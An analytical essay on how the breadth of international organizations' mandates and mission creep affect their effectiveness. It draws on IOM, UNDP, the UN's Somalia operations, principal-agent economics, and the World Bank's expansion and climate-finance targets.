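# Mandate Breadth, Mission Creep and the Effectiveness of International Organizations

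## Mandates, mission creep and how effectiveness is measured

An international organization is a body that two or more states set up by agreement and give a permanent staff. Examples include the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund. An organization's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its member states formally give it, by treaty, resolution or board decision. Mandates vary widely in breadth, meaning how many tasks, policy areas or hazards they cover at one time, and most have grown since the organization was founded.

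Many critics think expanding an international organization's mandate does harm. They argue that staff lose focus, units fight over one budget, and nobody can tell who is responsible for a failure. Others think a narrow organization is often useless because the problems it faces spill over into other organizations' fields. The two sides disagree about whether an organization achieves less when states ask it to do more. Governments face this question whenever they give an existing organization a new task. So do people who want to design a new one, including those who propose a single organization for global catastrophic risks such as severe pandemics, nuclear war and very large volcanic eruptions. Answering it requires some agreement on what "more" and "achieve" mean, and both are harder to define than they look.

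### Where mandates come from

Lawyers look for an organization's mandate first in its founding treaty and then in its practice. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that an organization's rights and duties depend on its purposes "as specified or implied in its constituent documents and developed in practice". Megan Bradley (2023), in *Who and What Is IOM For?*, applies this to the International Organization for Migration (IOM), which moves and assists migrants and displaced people. What IOM may and must do depends on its constitution together with the resolutions of its governing council, the decisions of its finance committee, its internal policies, and agreements such as the one it signed with the United Nations in 2016.

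IOM's history shows that an organization's work can expand a great deal without a change to its treaty. Sixteen states set up its ancestor in 1951 for one year to arrange transport for migrants leaving Europe. It moved large numbers of people quickly and cheaply, so they let it continue. Over the next decades the council extended the organization's term, sent it into new regions and added new activities without amending the constitution. In 1976 its leaders asked for a text that matched the work. Their legal experts admitted that the newer humanitarian operations relied on governments' respecting "the spirit rather than the letter" of the existing constitution. The member states refused, and rebuked the director general for ordering the experts' review without consulting them. They did not overhaul the constitution until 1987.

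Funding can also change what an organization does. A donor agreement doesn't usually change a mandate in law, but it can determine which parts of the mandate staff act on. In 2008 Japan gave the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's largest development agency, $92.1 million for climate adaptation in twenty African states, and UNDP created a team in Senegal to manage the program. Such earmarked funding, which donors give voluntarily and restrict to a purpose they choose, made up 65 percent of the UN system's funding in 2014, according to Nina Hall's *Moving beyond Mandates* (2024). IOM depends almost entirely on project money. Kreuder-Sonnen and Tantow, in *Crisis and Change at IOM*, point out that this gives staff a financial reason to find new fields and persuade donors that IOM belongs in them.

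### Somalia and the phrase "mission creep"

Mission creep is the growth of an organization's work beyond its original purpose, usually in small steps and without a treaty change. The military phrase entered the press in 1993, in coverage of the American and UN operations in Somalia. The columnist Jim Hoagland used it in the *Washington Post* that April. The online dictionary Word Spy's earliest citation is a 1993 report on Operation Restore Hope, the US-led mission to protect food aid. By then the troops had "unofficially widened" their role to rebuilding houses, digging wells and creating police forces.

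An American-led force entered Somalia in December 1992 with the limited job of providing enough security for famine relief. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Pull Out of Somalia* notes that this phase technically ended on 26 March 1993, when the UN Security Council passed Resolution 814. A UN force, UNOSOM II, took over in May with a much more ambitious mandate. In early June, militiamen loyal to the warlord Mohamed Farah Aideed killed more than twenty Pakistani peacekeepers, and the Council responded with Resolution 837, which called for the arrest and trial of those responsible. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in their official history, describe this resolution as written in haste and as a turning point that nobody recognized at the time. No American interagency committee had met continuously on Somalia since the handover.

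Over the summer, the hunt for Aideed became the mission's main focus. In September, the American envoy in Mogadishu asked for additional forces to carry out a major sweep through the city. General Joseph Hoar, who commanded US forces in the region, objected that without a new strategy or far better command, the troops would have to stay indefinitely, with a "potential for additional mission creep". A month later, eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in the city, and US forces left early in 1994.

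By that September journalists were using the phrase about Haiti. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (1994), explained it as an "unconscious expansion" of the troops' basic role, of the kind that had helped turn Somalia into a debacle. This description fits the houses and wells fairly closely, but not Resolutions 814 and 837, which governments drafted and voted for, however hurriedly. The Pentagon defended the extra police work in Haiti as essential to the operation's success. On that view the goal had not changed, and only the list of tasks needed to reach it had grown. Richard Holbrooke, who negotiated the Bosnian peace agreement of 1995, later complained that the military never defined mission creep and invoked it only to kill other people's proposals.

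Not all broad mandates result from mission creep. Some are broad from the start. The General Assembly founded UNDP in 1965 to coordinate technical assistance and foster economic development, and UNDP never had a single sector, as the World Health Organization has health, or a single population, as UNICEF has children. Other mandates start narrow and states widen them, as the Security Council did in Somalia. Sometimes staff extend the work first and ask for approval afterwards. Holding staff strictly to the text of their mandate can limit only this last kind of growth, because it does not stop states from adding to the text.

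### Who did the widening at UNDP

UNDP's move into climate adaptation, which means helping countries cope with the effects of a warming climate, is a well-documented case of growth led from inside. Hall reconstructed it from more than fifty interviews and years of board decisions and speeches by the agency's heads. UNDP had no adaptation projects in the early 2000s and 193 by October 2013.

The published decisions of UNDP's board from 2005 to 2007 do not mention climate change. In those years the Administrator, Kemal Derviş, began to present it as a threat to development, made it central to a speech to the board, and oversaw a flagship report on the subject. The board endorsed adaptation as part of UNDP's work in 2008, after the agency had made the case for it. Derviş's successor, Helen Clark, made climate change a top priority and lobbied governments for more climate finance, some of which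 UNDP could expect to spend.

The same agency also shows that bureaucracies do not always grow when they can. Mark Malloch-Brown, who became Administrator of UNDP in 1999 during a financial crisis, thought it had spread its expertise too thin. With the board's support, he closed the forestry program, set out to cut the policy bureau at headquarters from 250 staff to fewer than 120, and downgraded environmental work. Climate projects survived because an outside fund, the Global Environment Facility, paid for them. Hall concludes that executive heads decide whether to expand by weighing the money on offer, the links they see to their existing work, and their sense of what the agency ought to stand for.

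Hall acknowledges that she had no access to records of private meetings between UNDP and governments, so some state may have privately pushed for adaptation. At IOM, staff and a powerful member visibly worked together. Kreuder-Sonnen and Tantow trace IOM's growth into emergency relief to the 1991 Gulf War, when it was willing to take on crisis work and the United States wanted to enlist it. Later crises, including the Libyan civil war of 2011 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, followed the same pattern. Each gave IOM experience that made the next unfamiliar task seem natural. *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics*, a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, tests the stronger hypothesis that entrepreneurial officials are the best explanation of mission creep by examining how three UN agencies entered bioethics. Two or three histories can't settle how general that explanation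 is, but researchers have also studied what drives expansion using job postings from many organizations.

### Counting tasks is not enough

The simplest way to measure the breadth of a mandate is to count its tasks, but the count can mislead because it ignores how similar the tasks are. When IOM's ancestor added language classes to its sea transport, the new task served the same migrants on the same journey. Ebola response also added one task, but it had much less to do with anything IOM had done before. A long list of tasks isn't fragmented if most of them resemble one another, and scholars of UN peacekeeping have built an index to capture this difference between length and fragmentation.

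The way in which a mandate is broad also matters. An organization can cover many policy areas, such as health, trade and climate. It can perform many functions, such as research, lending and policing, perhaps all within one area. Or it can deal with many hazards. An all-hazards body is responsible for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, while a hazard-specific body handles only one of them. These kinds of breadth vary independently. A world malaria agency that ran laboratories, bought drugs and managed clinics would have many functions but address a single hazard. A forecasting center that issued warnings for storms, eruptions and disease outbreaks would cover many hazards with one function. There is no obvious reason to expect the two organizations to have the same problems.

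Counting an organization's functions doesn't show whether they conflict, and two conflicting functions may cause more trouble than ten compatible ones. Bradley gives the example of agencies that do both emergency relief and development, such as UNICEF and IOM. Relief workers are often wary of cooperating closely with national authorities, but development work depends on that cooperation. The conflict was harsher in UNOSOM II, where relief and development staff wanted to remain neutral while the soldiers were at war with one faction. The American general there thought the friction was crippling the mission.

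### Levels of performance

Political scientists measure how well an international organization works at several levels. The lowest is process performance, or whether the organization carries out the tasks in its mandate. Researchers can express this as the share of those tasks that it completes or at least attempts. Above this are outputs, the intermediate products and political effects of the work, such as governments adopting a policy or complying with a rule. The highest level is outcome performance, or whether the work changes the problem it was meant to change.

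The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, through which states manage fishing on the high seas off Canada, illustrates the difference between process, output and outcome. Collecting accurate catch data and monitoring the fleets are process, members keeping to their quotas is an output, and a recovery of the fish stocks would be an outcome. Good work at one level should help at the next but does not guarantee success there, because members can agree to catch too many fish even when the catch data are accurate.

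UNOSOM II's campaign against Aideed in Somalia did well by the measure of tasks carried out, but it did not bring Mogadishu any closer to peace. In June 1993 the force set out to destroy his arms stores and take his weapons. Gunships struck the arms caches, troops disabled his radio station, and a raid on 17 June seized a great deal of military equipment. Yet by mid-July the peacekeepers were in firefights with his militia almost daily, and he was becoming a folk hero. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, remarked that the region was a munitions market where weapons seized one day could be replaced the next. A strike in July that killed elders of Aideed's clan also drove other clans toward him.

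Each kind of measure has a weakness that matters for judging breadth. Organizations have process figures readily available and like to publish them. In 2012 Clark reported more than $500 million in yearly delivery by UNDP and climate support to 140 countries. These figures measure how busy the agency was, but they give very little evidence of whether anyone was better protected from drought. Process performance expressed as a share is also automatically biased against broad mandates. Suppose an organization carries out eight of its ten tasks, then states double the list and it carries out twelve of twenty. It completes 50 percent more tasks than before, but its score falls from 80 percent to 60.

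People ultimately care about outcomes, but an organization seldom controls them, and its members may disagree about which ones they want. Whaling and non-whaling states, for example, have opposite opinions of the International Whaling Commission. A broader mandate leaves more room for such disagreement because each observer can choose which goal to judge the organization by.

### Hard problems and broad mandates

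Even if effectiveness is measured well, a finding that organizations with broad mandates have worse results would not show that breadth caused them. States tend to write long lists of tasks for the worst situations, because a collapsed country or a global epidemic needs many things done at once. Similarly, patients who take ten medicines die sooner than patients who take one, mostly because they are sicker. Social scientists call this a selection problem, because whatever led states to choose a broad mandate may also have produced the poor result.

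In Somalia the narrow mission mostly did what it was sent to do and the broad one failed, but the two differed in more than their mandates. The first force was American-led and had only to secure famine relief. The second tried to create conditions that Somalia had not known for many years, if ever. It took over before it was fully staffed and, by Hoar's account, never received the large infusion of troops it needed. Because the second mission had a broader mandate, a harder problem and weaker means, one case isn't enough to tell how much each contributed to its failure.

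The bias can also favor broad organizations. IOM's founders extended its life because it had performed well, and UNDP narrowed its work when it was short of money. If success brings new tasks and trouble forces cuts, broad organizations will look better than narrow ones even where breadth contributes nothing. To test the effect of breadth fairly, researchers have to compare organizations that have similar resources and face similarly difficult problems, or follow one organization closely as its mandate changes, and then estimate what would probably have happened had the mandate stayed the same.

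## Why a broad mandate might weaken an organization, and why it might help

A broad mandate could hurt an organization in several ways, and each would affect its budgets, staffing and results differently. Much of the theory comes from economists who study delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent. Here the member states are the principals, and the organization with its staff is the agent. Most of these economists were writing about teachers, building contractors, elected officials and government agencies, so their results apply to international organizations only where the assumptions fit.

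### Effort drifts toward tasks that are easy to measure

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents said teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a general model of this problem. An agent divides her effort among several tasks. The principal values all of them but can measure, and therefore reward, only some. The reward makes the agent work harder, but it also shifts her attention from the unmeasured tasks to the measured ones.

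How much the principal should reward the measured task depends on how strongly the tasks compete. If two tasks are equally valuable, but he can measure one with some error and the other not at all, the best rate of reward for the measured task is (1 − *k*)/(2 − *k*²), with the other terms in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula set to 1. Here *k* is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of further effort on the other. When the tasks don't interact, *k* is 0 and the rate is 1/2. When they compete, with *k* at 0.5, the rate falls to 2/7. When work on one makes the other easier, with *k* at −0.5, the rate rises to 6/7. If an hour of work is equally burdensome to the agent on either task, *k* is 1 and the best rate is zero.

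Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a reward of zero, meaning fixed pay, can be best even for a building contractor. In their example, the job is worthless without careful work, but the homeowner can measure only how soon it is done. Any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all his effort into speed. On fixed pay, he works as much as he is willing to without a bonus and divides his effort between speed and care as the homeowner asks. The proof depends on that willingness, since a contractor who disliked every minute of work would do nothing on fixed pay.

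International organizations seldom pay staff by results, but donors can reward an organization with its next project. UNDP can count the dollars it delivers each year much more easily than it can show that its advice to a ministry helped. If the same experts run projects and give advice, projects with visible deliverables will tend to crowd out the advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should restrict side activities most tightly when the main work is hard to measure. By that logic, an advisory body has more to lose from side projects than one that ships vaccines.

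There is plenty of evidence that people distort their work in this way. Acemoglu (2024), in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, cites job training centers that were paid for good results and timed their reports to make the results look better. He also cites the Colombian military, where strong incentives led soldiers to murder civilians and pass them off as guerrillas. In both cases, the paymaster measured something different from what it wanted, which can happen even when an organization has few tasks. To show that breadth was to blame, researchers would have to find that hard-to-measure work declined after an organization took on an easily measured task, with the same people doing both. If all its work declined equally, overload would be a better explanation. If the organization hired new staff for the new task and the older work did not suffer, breadth did no harm of this kind.

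### More tasks, less credit for each

*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993) argues that government goals are too hard to measure and weigh against one another for strong formal rewards, such as bonuses, to work well. Officials respond instead to the prospect of promotion, reelection or a job elsewhere. Economists call these motives career concerns, meaning that an official works hard today so that others will think she is able.

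Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, applied this idea to government agencies and found that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an official's output on each task equals her ability, plus her effort on that task, plus luck. Her ability is the same for every task, but nobody knows it exactly, and observers see only the outputs. Ability and luck each have a variance of 1, and luck on one task is independent of luck on another. Her reward equals the observers' best estimate of her ability.

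With one task, observers can't tell whether a surprisingly good result came from ability or luck, so they credit half of it to ability, and an extra unit of effort raises her reward by 1/2. This matches the single-task formula in the companion paper, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999), which divides the variance of ability by the sum of the variances of ability and luck. With *n* tasks, observers combine *n* results with what they already believed, and each result gets a weight of 1/(*n* + 1). An extra unit of effort on any task then raises her reward by 1/3 if there are two tasks and 1/5 if there are four.

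Acemoglu derives the same fractions for successive years in a single job. The longer someone's record, the less one more result changes what others think of them. He suggests comparing assistant professors, who still have to build a reputation, with tenured ones.

These fractions assume that the reward stays the same size however many tasks there are. But someone who runs four programs well may win a bigger job than someone who runs one. If the reward grows in proportion to *n*, an extra unit of effort earns *n*/(*n* + 1), which rises with *n*, so the result reverses.

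| Number of tasks | Return to a unit of effort, fixed reward | Return to a unit of effort, reward proportional to tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

Even so, each task may get less effort. Suppose the official's cost is half the square of her total effort, so she works until her total effort equals the return in the table. With four tasks and a growing reward, she supplies 4/5 of a unit, up from 1/2, but each task gets only 1/5. A state that cares about only one of them is worse off.

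If the organization can hire a separate team for each task, effort on one task needn't make effort on another harder. If effort gets harder in the same way for each team, even a fixed reward produces 1/5 of a unit on each of four tasks, or 4/5 in total. The argument against breadth is therefore strongest when one group must do every task and gets no larger reward for it.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2017), in *Unified versus Divided Political Authority*, find a similar reversal in a model of elections that compares one official in charge of two tasks with two officials in charge of one each. The single official works harder in total because the whole reward of office depends on her combined record. But she divides her effort in a way that suits voters less. Because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other, a good result on a task that voters hardly care about can persuade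 them that she is good at the one they value more.

Voters also learn more about an official by watching her do two jobs, but they can't keep her in one and replace her in the other. This lost flexibility matters most when candidates differ greatly in ability, and in that case dividing the jobs is better. Member states are in much the same position, because they can't dismiss a director general from only part of the mandate.

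Dewatripont and colleagues find that a lack of focus does more damage when an agency's mission is "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are uncertain what the agency is pursuing. As a rough illustration, raising the variance of luck in the one-task example from 1 to 3 reduces the return to effort from 1/2 to 1/4, the same drop as when the official goes from one clear task to three.

Splitting tasks among several bodies can also make it unclear who is responsible, because each can blame the others. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita recall that Alexander Hamilton wanted a single US executive partly for this reason, so that there would be "a single object for the jealousy and watchfulness" of the people. Researchers could test whether a broader mandate weakens accountability by checking whether the head's reappointment and the organization's budget depend less on results in a particular task after the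 mandate grows.

### Several principals who want different things

An agency can have many goals and still have strong incentives. Tirole points out that if the principals gave each goal an explicit weight, an agency could pursue the weighted total much as a firm pursues profit, but usually nobody supplies the weights. The US Environmental Protection Agency must curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, but what counts as reasonable depends on technology, unemployment and the weather. The public's preferences also vary and change, so a long project that one majority supports may look misguided to the next.

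The problem is worse for international organizations because many of the principals can offer their own money. Economists call this common agency. Suppose one group of states wants a health agency to track outbreaks and another wants it to train nurses. Each group gains by rewarding its own task and can also gain by making the other less attractive to staff. Unless the groups agree on a single set of rewards, their incentives partly cancel out, and staff may have little reason to do either job well.

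States can disagree just as badly about a narrow mandate, as the members of the International Whaling Commission do. A broader mandate can even reduce conflict if each group gets the program it cares about and there is enough money for all of them.

Principals with opposing aims may also improve control. In Tirole's example, a public enterprise answers to a lenient spending ministry until it runs a large deficit, when a stricter finance ministry takes over. The threat of that change keeps managers careful. Tirole also argues that officials who champion opposing causes bring out information about the costs and benefits of each policy.

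If common agency is the problem, the same organization should do better on tasks its members agree about than on tasks they dispute. When donors fund work that departs from the agreed program, staff time should shift toward that work. If the organization does equally poor work on tasks that every member supports, that would suggest another cause.

### Rivalry between units and attachment to rules

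An organization is made up of units whose interests can conflict. A new task often brings a new unit, whose head wants posts and money. If the budget is fixed, one unit's gain is another's loss, so units may duplicate work or withhold information to protect their share. The International Monetary Fund faces a similar problem, because it can't take on new policy areas, keep its budget flat and maintain the quality of its older work all at once.

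Separate organizations don't end the rivalry, because they compete for the same donors. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita cite research that found that divided authority in government leads to higher spending. Several offices draw on the same taxpayers, and none bears the full cost of what it spends.

Staff can also harm an organization's work without competing for anything. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore traced some failures to bureaucracy itself. They define dysfunction as behavior that undermines an organization's stated goals, and they call it a pathology when it comes from bureaucratic culture. Bureaucracies get much of their authority from applying general, impersonal rules, but this practice can also make staff unresponsive to circumstances and attached to the rules to the point of neglecting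 the mission.

Barnett and Finnemore reject the common assumption among economists that states would close an organization that didn't perform. They argue that many organizations have no clear test of success and face no serious threat of closure, and that some keep their support because of what they symbolize. The political scientist Ranjit Lall, by contrast, argues that states rather than staff cause poor performance.

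Breadth may not add much to bureaucratic pathologies, since the staff of a body that only certified aircraft parts could be just as devoted to its rules. Breadth would matter if staff applied a rule from one task to another where it didn't fit, or if units with different professional training disagreed about the mission. Barnett and Finnemore do note that one organization can contain several agendas.

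Budget rivalry and rule-bound culture should produce different patterns of dysfunction. Rivalry should worsen when money is tight and ease when the budget grows along with the mandate. If the dysfunction persists after every unit has enough money, or is just as common in single-task bodies, budget rivalry can't explain it.

### Shared costs and spare capacity

An organization that works in a country needs offices, accountants, lawyers and an agreement with the government, whatever it does there. Suppose a network of offices costs $40 million a year, and each of two programs costs another $30 million. Two organizations that each ran one program through their own network would spend $140 million in total, while one organization running both programs through a shared network would spend $100 million. Economists call such savings economies of scope.

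The savings depend on whether the tasks use the same staff and equipment. The language classes on IOM's early voyages did, but its Ebola work mostly did not. If an organization achieved economies of scope, its cost per task would fall after it took on related work, with no loss of quality.

Combining tasks can also make it cheaper to motivate people. Balmaceda (2016), in *Optimal Task Assignments*, studies a project whose success depends on effort in several tasks. If the principal sees only whether the whole project succeeded, one bonus for success can encourage a single agent to work on every task, whereas separate agents would each need a bonus.

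Broad organizations can also reassign staff when needs change. Bar-Isaac and Hörner, in *Specialized Careers*, compare an agent who accepts only one kind of task with a generalist who takes any task that comes up. The specialist spends some time idle, but specializing commits her to more effort.

A broad mandate can let an organization move staff between different kinds of emergency. Suppose floods and epidemics each require a response team in one year out of five, independently of each other. Two specialist teams would each be idle in 80 years out of 100. One team trained for both would be busy in 36 years and would face both emergencies at once in only four. This saves a lot of staff if the team can do both jobs well. The saving is much smaller if floods tend to cause epidemics, because the team would then often face both at once.

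Moving staff is of little use if an organization can't move money with them. An organization with a broad mandate and mostly earmarked funds may be unable to shift resources in a crisis, and then it has the drawbacks of breadth without this benefit. Researchers can check whether broad organizations reassign people and money after a shock, and whether they do so faster than states can set up or enlarge a specialist body.

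### Bargains, connected problems and survival

States can sometimes agree on two issues together when they couldn't agree on either one alone. Suppose a fishing rule would make state A better off by 5 and state B worse off by 2, while a pollution rule would make A worse off by 2 and B better off by 5. If each state has a veto, A blocks the pollution rule and B blocks the fishing rule. If they adopt both, each gains 3. Political scientists call this issue linkage, and a broad organization makes it easier by giving the same governments a regular place to negotiate both subjects.

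In *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) favor having elected politicians, rather than appointed bureaucrats, decide policy within a state when policies complement one another or when compensating the losers matters. By analogy, linking issues in an international organization requires governments, or delegates with authority to trade concessions, and giving technical staff more tasks would not make it possible.

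Linking issues can also backfire, because a state can hold up an agreement that everyone wants until it gets its way on something else. A package in which states accepted a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another would be evidence that a broad mandate helps. That evidence would be weaker if the states could have made the same trade across two organizations.

Some problems are so connected that solving only one may achieve little, as when a flood contaminates drinking water, starts a cholera outbreak and cuts the road to the clinic. A single organization can plan for all three, but only if its leaders have time to coordinate the work. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, show that when attention is scarce, the best organization coordinates only a few tasks as events unfold, which improves their performance, and lets the others follow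 a fixed plan. A broad organization therefore helps with connected problems when its leaders choose the right connections to manage, but a long mandate makes that choice harder.

A broad mandate also helps an organization survive when one of its tasks loses support. Its experienced staff and agreements with governments remain available if the task becomes urgent again. But survival is weak evidence of success, because organizations can last for years without performing well, as Barnett and Finnemore observe. Survival would count in favor of breadth if the organization kept useful skills that it later needed, but not if it only protected staff positions.

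### When each side should win

An organization with a narrow mandate should do better when the same limited staff must carry out every task, the budget does not grow with the number of tasks, and some of the work is much easier to measure than the rest. A broad mandate is even riskier when member states disagree, unless they settle which goals come first. Even two tasks are enough to cause these problems if one produces monthly figures and the other consists of advice whose effects take ten years to show.

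A broad mandate should work better when the tasks use the same offices and skills, when urgent needs arise at different times and the organization can shift money to meet them, when success on one task depends on another, or when states need to trade concessions. The benefits are larger if someone has authority to set priorities across the whole organization and can lose their job over the results.

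These conditions often conflict, and it may then be better to regroup the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should make only one of them responsible for each task, and should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. An all-hazards body could apply this by keeping floods and epidemics together but separating emergency response from prevention. Donors can count the results of response, such as tents delivered and patients treated, but can seldom count the disasters that prevention averts, so a team responsible for both would be under constant pressure to neglect prevention.

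## The World Bank: from reconstruction lender to global challenges

The World Bank is a good case for studying these effects because its mandate has grown for eighty years and it rates the projects it finishes. It lends to the governments of developing countries. Its 189 member states own it, and the United States holds the largest share. One arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends mainly to middle-income governments. The International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to poorer ones, and the International Finance Corporation (IFC) invests in private companies.

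### How the mandate grew

Governments founded the Bank in 1944 at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, along with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and expected it to finance Europe's reconstruction first. Its first loan went to France in 1947. American aid under the Marshall Plan soon far exceeded what the Bank could lend, so the Bank turned to poorer countries. It lent for railways, roads, ports and power plants, on the theory that these countries mainly lacked capital.

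Robert McNamara, who became president in 1968, wanted the Bank to reach the poor directly. In a 1973 speech in Nairobi, he called for a new approach to rural development and an end to poverty by the close of the century. Staff designed projects to improve farming, roads and services in one district at the same time. By the early 1980s the Bank recognized that its rural projects had an exceptionally poor record, above all in sub-Saharan Africa. This is the best evidence from the Bank's early history that projects can fail when they have too many tasks, because weak local ministries had to coordinate all of them. But African economies were also in deep trouble in those years, and some loans supported bad policies, such as Tanzania's resettlement of farmers in villages.

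In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts, and other Latin American countries soon had the same problem. The Bank expanded its structural adjustment lending, in which a government gets a loan in return for reforms such as freer trade and lower deficits. This added policy reform to the Bank's older work of building things. A Bank study of 42 countries found that the programs brought steadier growth and lower inflation. Critics said the programs hurt the poor, and the Bank allowed more social spending in later ones.

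Environmental groups attacked the Bank in the 1980s for the damage its projects did. By the end of the 1990s it was working on environmental protection, corruption, courts and government reform. None of this required a new charter. The existing charter lets staff consider only economic factors when they lend, so they justified each new task by its economic effects. Almost anything that makes a country healthier or better governed can be justified this way.

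The Bank's shareholders prompted the next expansion. In October 2022 the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, called for an overhaul, and the Bank's management drew up the Evolution Roadmap. *In a changing world, where do World Bank reforms stand?* (Saldinger, 2025) describes it as a plan to extend the Bank's mission beyond extreme poverty to global challenges and public goods, including climate change. Ajay Banga, a former head of Mastercard nominated by President Biden, became the Bank's president in 2023.

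That October, Banga set out the mission in five categories, or "verticals", with 18 subcategories. Gender equality, jobs and climate cut across all of them, and a separate list named eight global challenges. These counts come from *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less*, a critique from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Adding up the headings would exaggerate the Bank's breadth, because many of them overlap. One solar-powered irrigation project could serve food, water, energy and climate goals. Still, the list excludes very little, and priorities that can justify almost any loan don't help managers choose between loans.

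By August 2025, Saldinger reports, the Bank had shifted its emphasis again, to job creation, and was saying noticeably less about climate. Lawder (2026), in *World Bank to abandon goal to devote 45% of lending resources*, describes Banga's new theme of "smart development" as creating jobs while still providing climate benefits. Banga also cut the Bank's scorecard, its official list of results to track, from 150 indicators to 22, but governments could still borrow for schools, clinics, roads and power lines.

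### The case for less and the case for more

Critics objected to the Bank's scope long before the Roadmap. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) called for a more focused mission and fewer priorities, and suggested that the process for choosing priorities might matter more than a new mission. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, made the best-known version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2001. She argued that the mission had become too complex to manage. In her account, the Bank had learned something true from each setback, such as the importance of schools or honest courts, and had turned each lesson into a new line of lending. Each line then gained supporters who resisted cuts.

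Besides worrying about overload, Einhorn thought the Bank had come to treat everything that rich countries have, from independent judges to open capital markets, as something a poor country needs in order to grow. This made its advice circular, because a country would need the features of a developed country in order to develop. People can also know that a country needs good courts without knowing how to build them there. Meanwhile, the Bank was checking loans for their effects on poverty, women and the environment, and these checks made borrowing costly enough to discourage governments.

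Einhorn proposed that member governments, led by their finance ministers, move some of the Bank's tasks elsewhere. Lawyers and judges could run a separate body for court reform, and the Bank's best education staff could join a specialist organization. The Bank would keep economic policy and large-scale lending and leave microcredit to smaller groups in the field. She argued from history and examples rather than measurements, and did not estimate what the extra organizations would cost. Clemens and Kremer point out that effective aid often requires a government to agree to policy reforms, which a single large lender can negotiate more cheaply than many donors can.

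Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and former chief economist of the Bank, made the opposite case in Project Syndicate in October 2022. He wanted the mission to cover sustainability and global public goods as well as poverty. In his view, lasting progress against poverty depends on sustainable development, and a green transition depends on progress against poverty. On this view, a broad organization can deal with connected problems together.

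Much of Summers's case was financial. Each dollar the United States contributes permanently raises the Bank's lending by more than $15, because other countries contribute too and the Bank borrows against its capital. He proposed that members pay in another $30 billion, which would let the Bank lend nearly $100 billion more each year. The American share would be about $5 billion over eight years. A new climate or pandemic lender would have to build up the Bank's borrowing power from nothing.

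The Bank's response to COVID-19 partly supports him. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, reports that the Bank committed more than $200 billion to 110 countries between March 2020 and April 2021. Some of it paid for health systems and some for cash transfers. A lender that only built roads and power plants could not have done this so easily. But the figure measures only the money committed, not how many people it kept out of poverty.

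Einhorn and Summers agreed more than it first appears. Summers disliked what he called the "convoy approach" of working in all sectors in all countries, and wanted the Bank to concentrate on what is most important. Einhorn wanted the Bank to take on more global problems as it gave up other work. Their main difference was that Einhorn insisted on cuts, while Summers mostly asked for money.

The CSIS critics thought Summers's plan would make the Bank drift further, and they cited its own evaluators' finding that it had "too many priorities". They conceded that spending 90 percent of the Bank's funds on climate would solve the problem of prioritization, but they opposed doing so because they thought it would sacrifice more urgent work for poor people. Part of the argument about breadth is therefore about which goal should come first.

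### What the 45 percent climate target changed

Because the Bank set numerical targets for climate lending, researchers can check whether this new task takes resources from old ones. Political scientists had already debated the Bank's earlier environmental mandates. Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney concluded in 2003 that the Bank's lending became greener once powerful member states jointly pressed for reform. Tamar Gutner replied in 2005 that the Bank's performance still fell well short of its environmental mandate. She partly blamed states for delegating tasks that conflicted or were hard to carry out. If she is right, adding a task that is compatible with existing work should do much less damage than adding one that conflicts with it.

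The World Bank aimed for climate finance to make up 28 percent of its financing by 2020 and an average of 35 percent over the next five years (World Bank 2020). In late 2023 Banga raised the target to 45 percent by 2025, and the Bank reached 48 percent in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *Q&A* that the Bank's climate finance grew from $17.2 billion in 2020 to $39.2 billion in 2025.

The Bank's $22 billion figure is a total of "climate co-benefits", the parts of its loans that cut emissions or help people cope with a changing climate, whatever each loan's main purpose. It therefore does not mean that the Bank moved that much money from areas such as health to clean energy. In the World Bank's data for 2025, all fifteen departments reported some climate finance, including those for education, health and digital development.

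A rough calculation suggests how much money the Bank could have diverted. If it only just met its 28 percent goal in 2020, its $17.2 billion of climate finance implies total lending of about $61 billion, with $44 billion for everything else. In 2025, $39.2 billion of climate finance at 48 percent of lending implies a total of about $82 billion, with $42 billion for everything else. All the growth was therefore in lending labelled as climate finance, while other lending stayed roughly flat in dollars and fell after inflation.

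Staff could have produced these numbers by choosing different projects, adding flood defenses or solar panels to planned ones, or getting better at finding climate benefits in ordinary work. Even the Breakthrough Institute's *It's Time for the World Bank to Scrap Its Climate Finance Targets* concedes that nobody knows whether lending changed or staff only relabeled it. Supporters of climate finance have the same problem. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank’s Climate Change Action Plan extended despite US pressure* (2026) reports complaints that IFC publishes only yearly totals, so outsiders can't check individual projects.

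Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory gives a reason to suspect that loans are being relabeled as climate finance. The climate share of a loan is easier to measure than the harvests it will save, so a target for that share rewards managers for how they classify loans. This problem would arise even in a bank that made only climate loans.

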